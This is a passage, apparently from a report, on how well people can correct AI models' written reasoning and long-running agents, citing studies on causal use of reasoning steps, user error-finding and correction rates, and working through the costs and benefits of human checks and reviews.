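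Editing a model's written reasoning works well in simpler tasks. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave small models chains of two to six facts about made-up words, so the models couldn't answer from memory. For a model with 4 billion parameters, editing a step in the text changed the answer to the expected one in 88.2% of cases. They then left the text unchanged and replaced the model's internal activations at that step with those from a run with the edited step, which changed the answer as expected in 76.9% of cases.

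The text figure is relevant to someone who will edit the step, and the lower figure to someone who reads the reasoning to find where an answer came from. This is because editing a written step may change the answer even if the model did not use that step to reach its original answer. In a smaller model, the internal figure fell from 68% with two facts to 30% with six.

### People correcting the steps

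To correct a model's reasoning, people first have to find the step that matters. *GPO* (2025), which presents a method for training models on the critical steps in their reasoning, includes a small test of whether people can find those steps. Fifty students were given five problems, each with four steps to choose from, and picked the step the method had identified 44% to 88% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The other three steps were random, so the task was easier than searching a full solution. The students' agreement with the method also doesn't show that correcting the step would help.

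In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) analyzed results from 80 online participants, who each checked a language model's solutions to four school mathematics problems. Two of the solutions were wrong. When participants thought a solution was wrong, they wrote feedback at the step they considered faulty, and the model kept the earlier steps and wrote new ones from there. About half the participants saw ordinary reasoning, and the rest saw a structured version in which each step contained everything needed to check it.

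| | Ordinary reasoning (43 people) | Structured reasoning (37 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions judged correctly | 68% | 62% |
| People who recognized at least one wrong solution | 24 | 13 |
| Wrong solutions corrected, among those people | 60% | 36% |
| Ease of use, out of 7 | 5.69 | 6.09 |

People found the structured version easier and more useful, but it made no statistically significant difference to their judgment or correction. Schröppel suggests that length may have offset the benefit, since the structured solutions were about three times as long.

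Much of the difficulty was finding the errors. If we count people who never recognized a wrong solution as fixing none, the fix rate was at most about 33% with ordinary reasoning and 13% with structured reasoning. With ordinary reasoning, the model got 95.3% of the full set of problems right. By the formula in the measurement section, people with a fix rate of 33% would improve on that only if they spoiled fewer than about 1.7% of the correct solutions. The study doesn't report a spoil rate. Professionals checking their own work might also do much better than online participants.

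Giving people more ways to edit may increase their sense of control without making the answers better. In *Interactive Reasoning* (2025), participants could add, delete and regenerate steps in a diagram of the model's reasoning. All of them used these tools, and one felt "empowered to take steps and make changes". Their comments are good evidence that the tool was pleasant to use, but only grading the answers would show whether the edits improved them.

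### Helping an agent during a long task

An *agent* is a language model that works through a task by taking actions, such as running code and reading the results. A person can correct it by answering a question, supplying a missing fact, pointing out an error or taking over part of the work. OpenAI's research agents needed human intervention in over half of the 4–8-hour tasks they completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026).

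This shows that the agents weren't working independently, but it doesn't measure how much people helped. Suppose agents succeeded on 60 of 100 tasks, and people stepped in on 33 of those 60. Without help, the agents would have succeeded on 27 tasks if every intervention was essential, or all 60 if none was. They might have succeeded on more than 60 if people caused some of the 40 failures, but we can't tell from the figure because it covers only successes.

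Randomly deciding which tasks get help would show how much human correction helps. With software, a developer can also compare the same task with and without a correction, which isn't possible in a court or clinic. When a person decides to step in, the developer can save the state of the task, continue one copy with the person's message and another without it, and have someone grade both results without knowing which is which. Each copy must be run several times because an agent may act differently each time. The method doesn't work once the agent has done something outside the copied system, such as sending an email.

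Correcting a mistake early saves more work than correcting it late. If an agent picks the wrong data file in the first hour of a six-hour task, a person who notices after two hours saves most of the work, while a person who notices at the end needs the work redone. But checking every hour takes six reviews, and most of them may find nothing.

The value of a check also depends on whether the organization is short of agents or of people's time. Suppose agents succeed on 50% of tasks without help and on 70% with a 15-minute check by a person halfway through, and every finished task needs a 30-minute review. If the organization can run only 60 tasks, the check raises the number of successes from 30 to 42. If it can run any number of tasks but has only 45 hours of reviewers' time, it can review 90 tasks without the check and 60 with it, so the check lowers the number of successes from 45 to 42.

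Reviewers also miss errors, which changes the comparison again. If they accept all good work but catch only 60% of the bad, they accept 45 good results and 18 bad ones without the check, compared with 42 good and about 7 bad with it. Skipping the check would therefore give the organization three more good results but about 11 more unnoticed mistakes.
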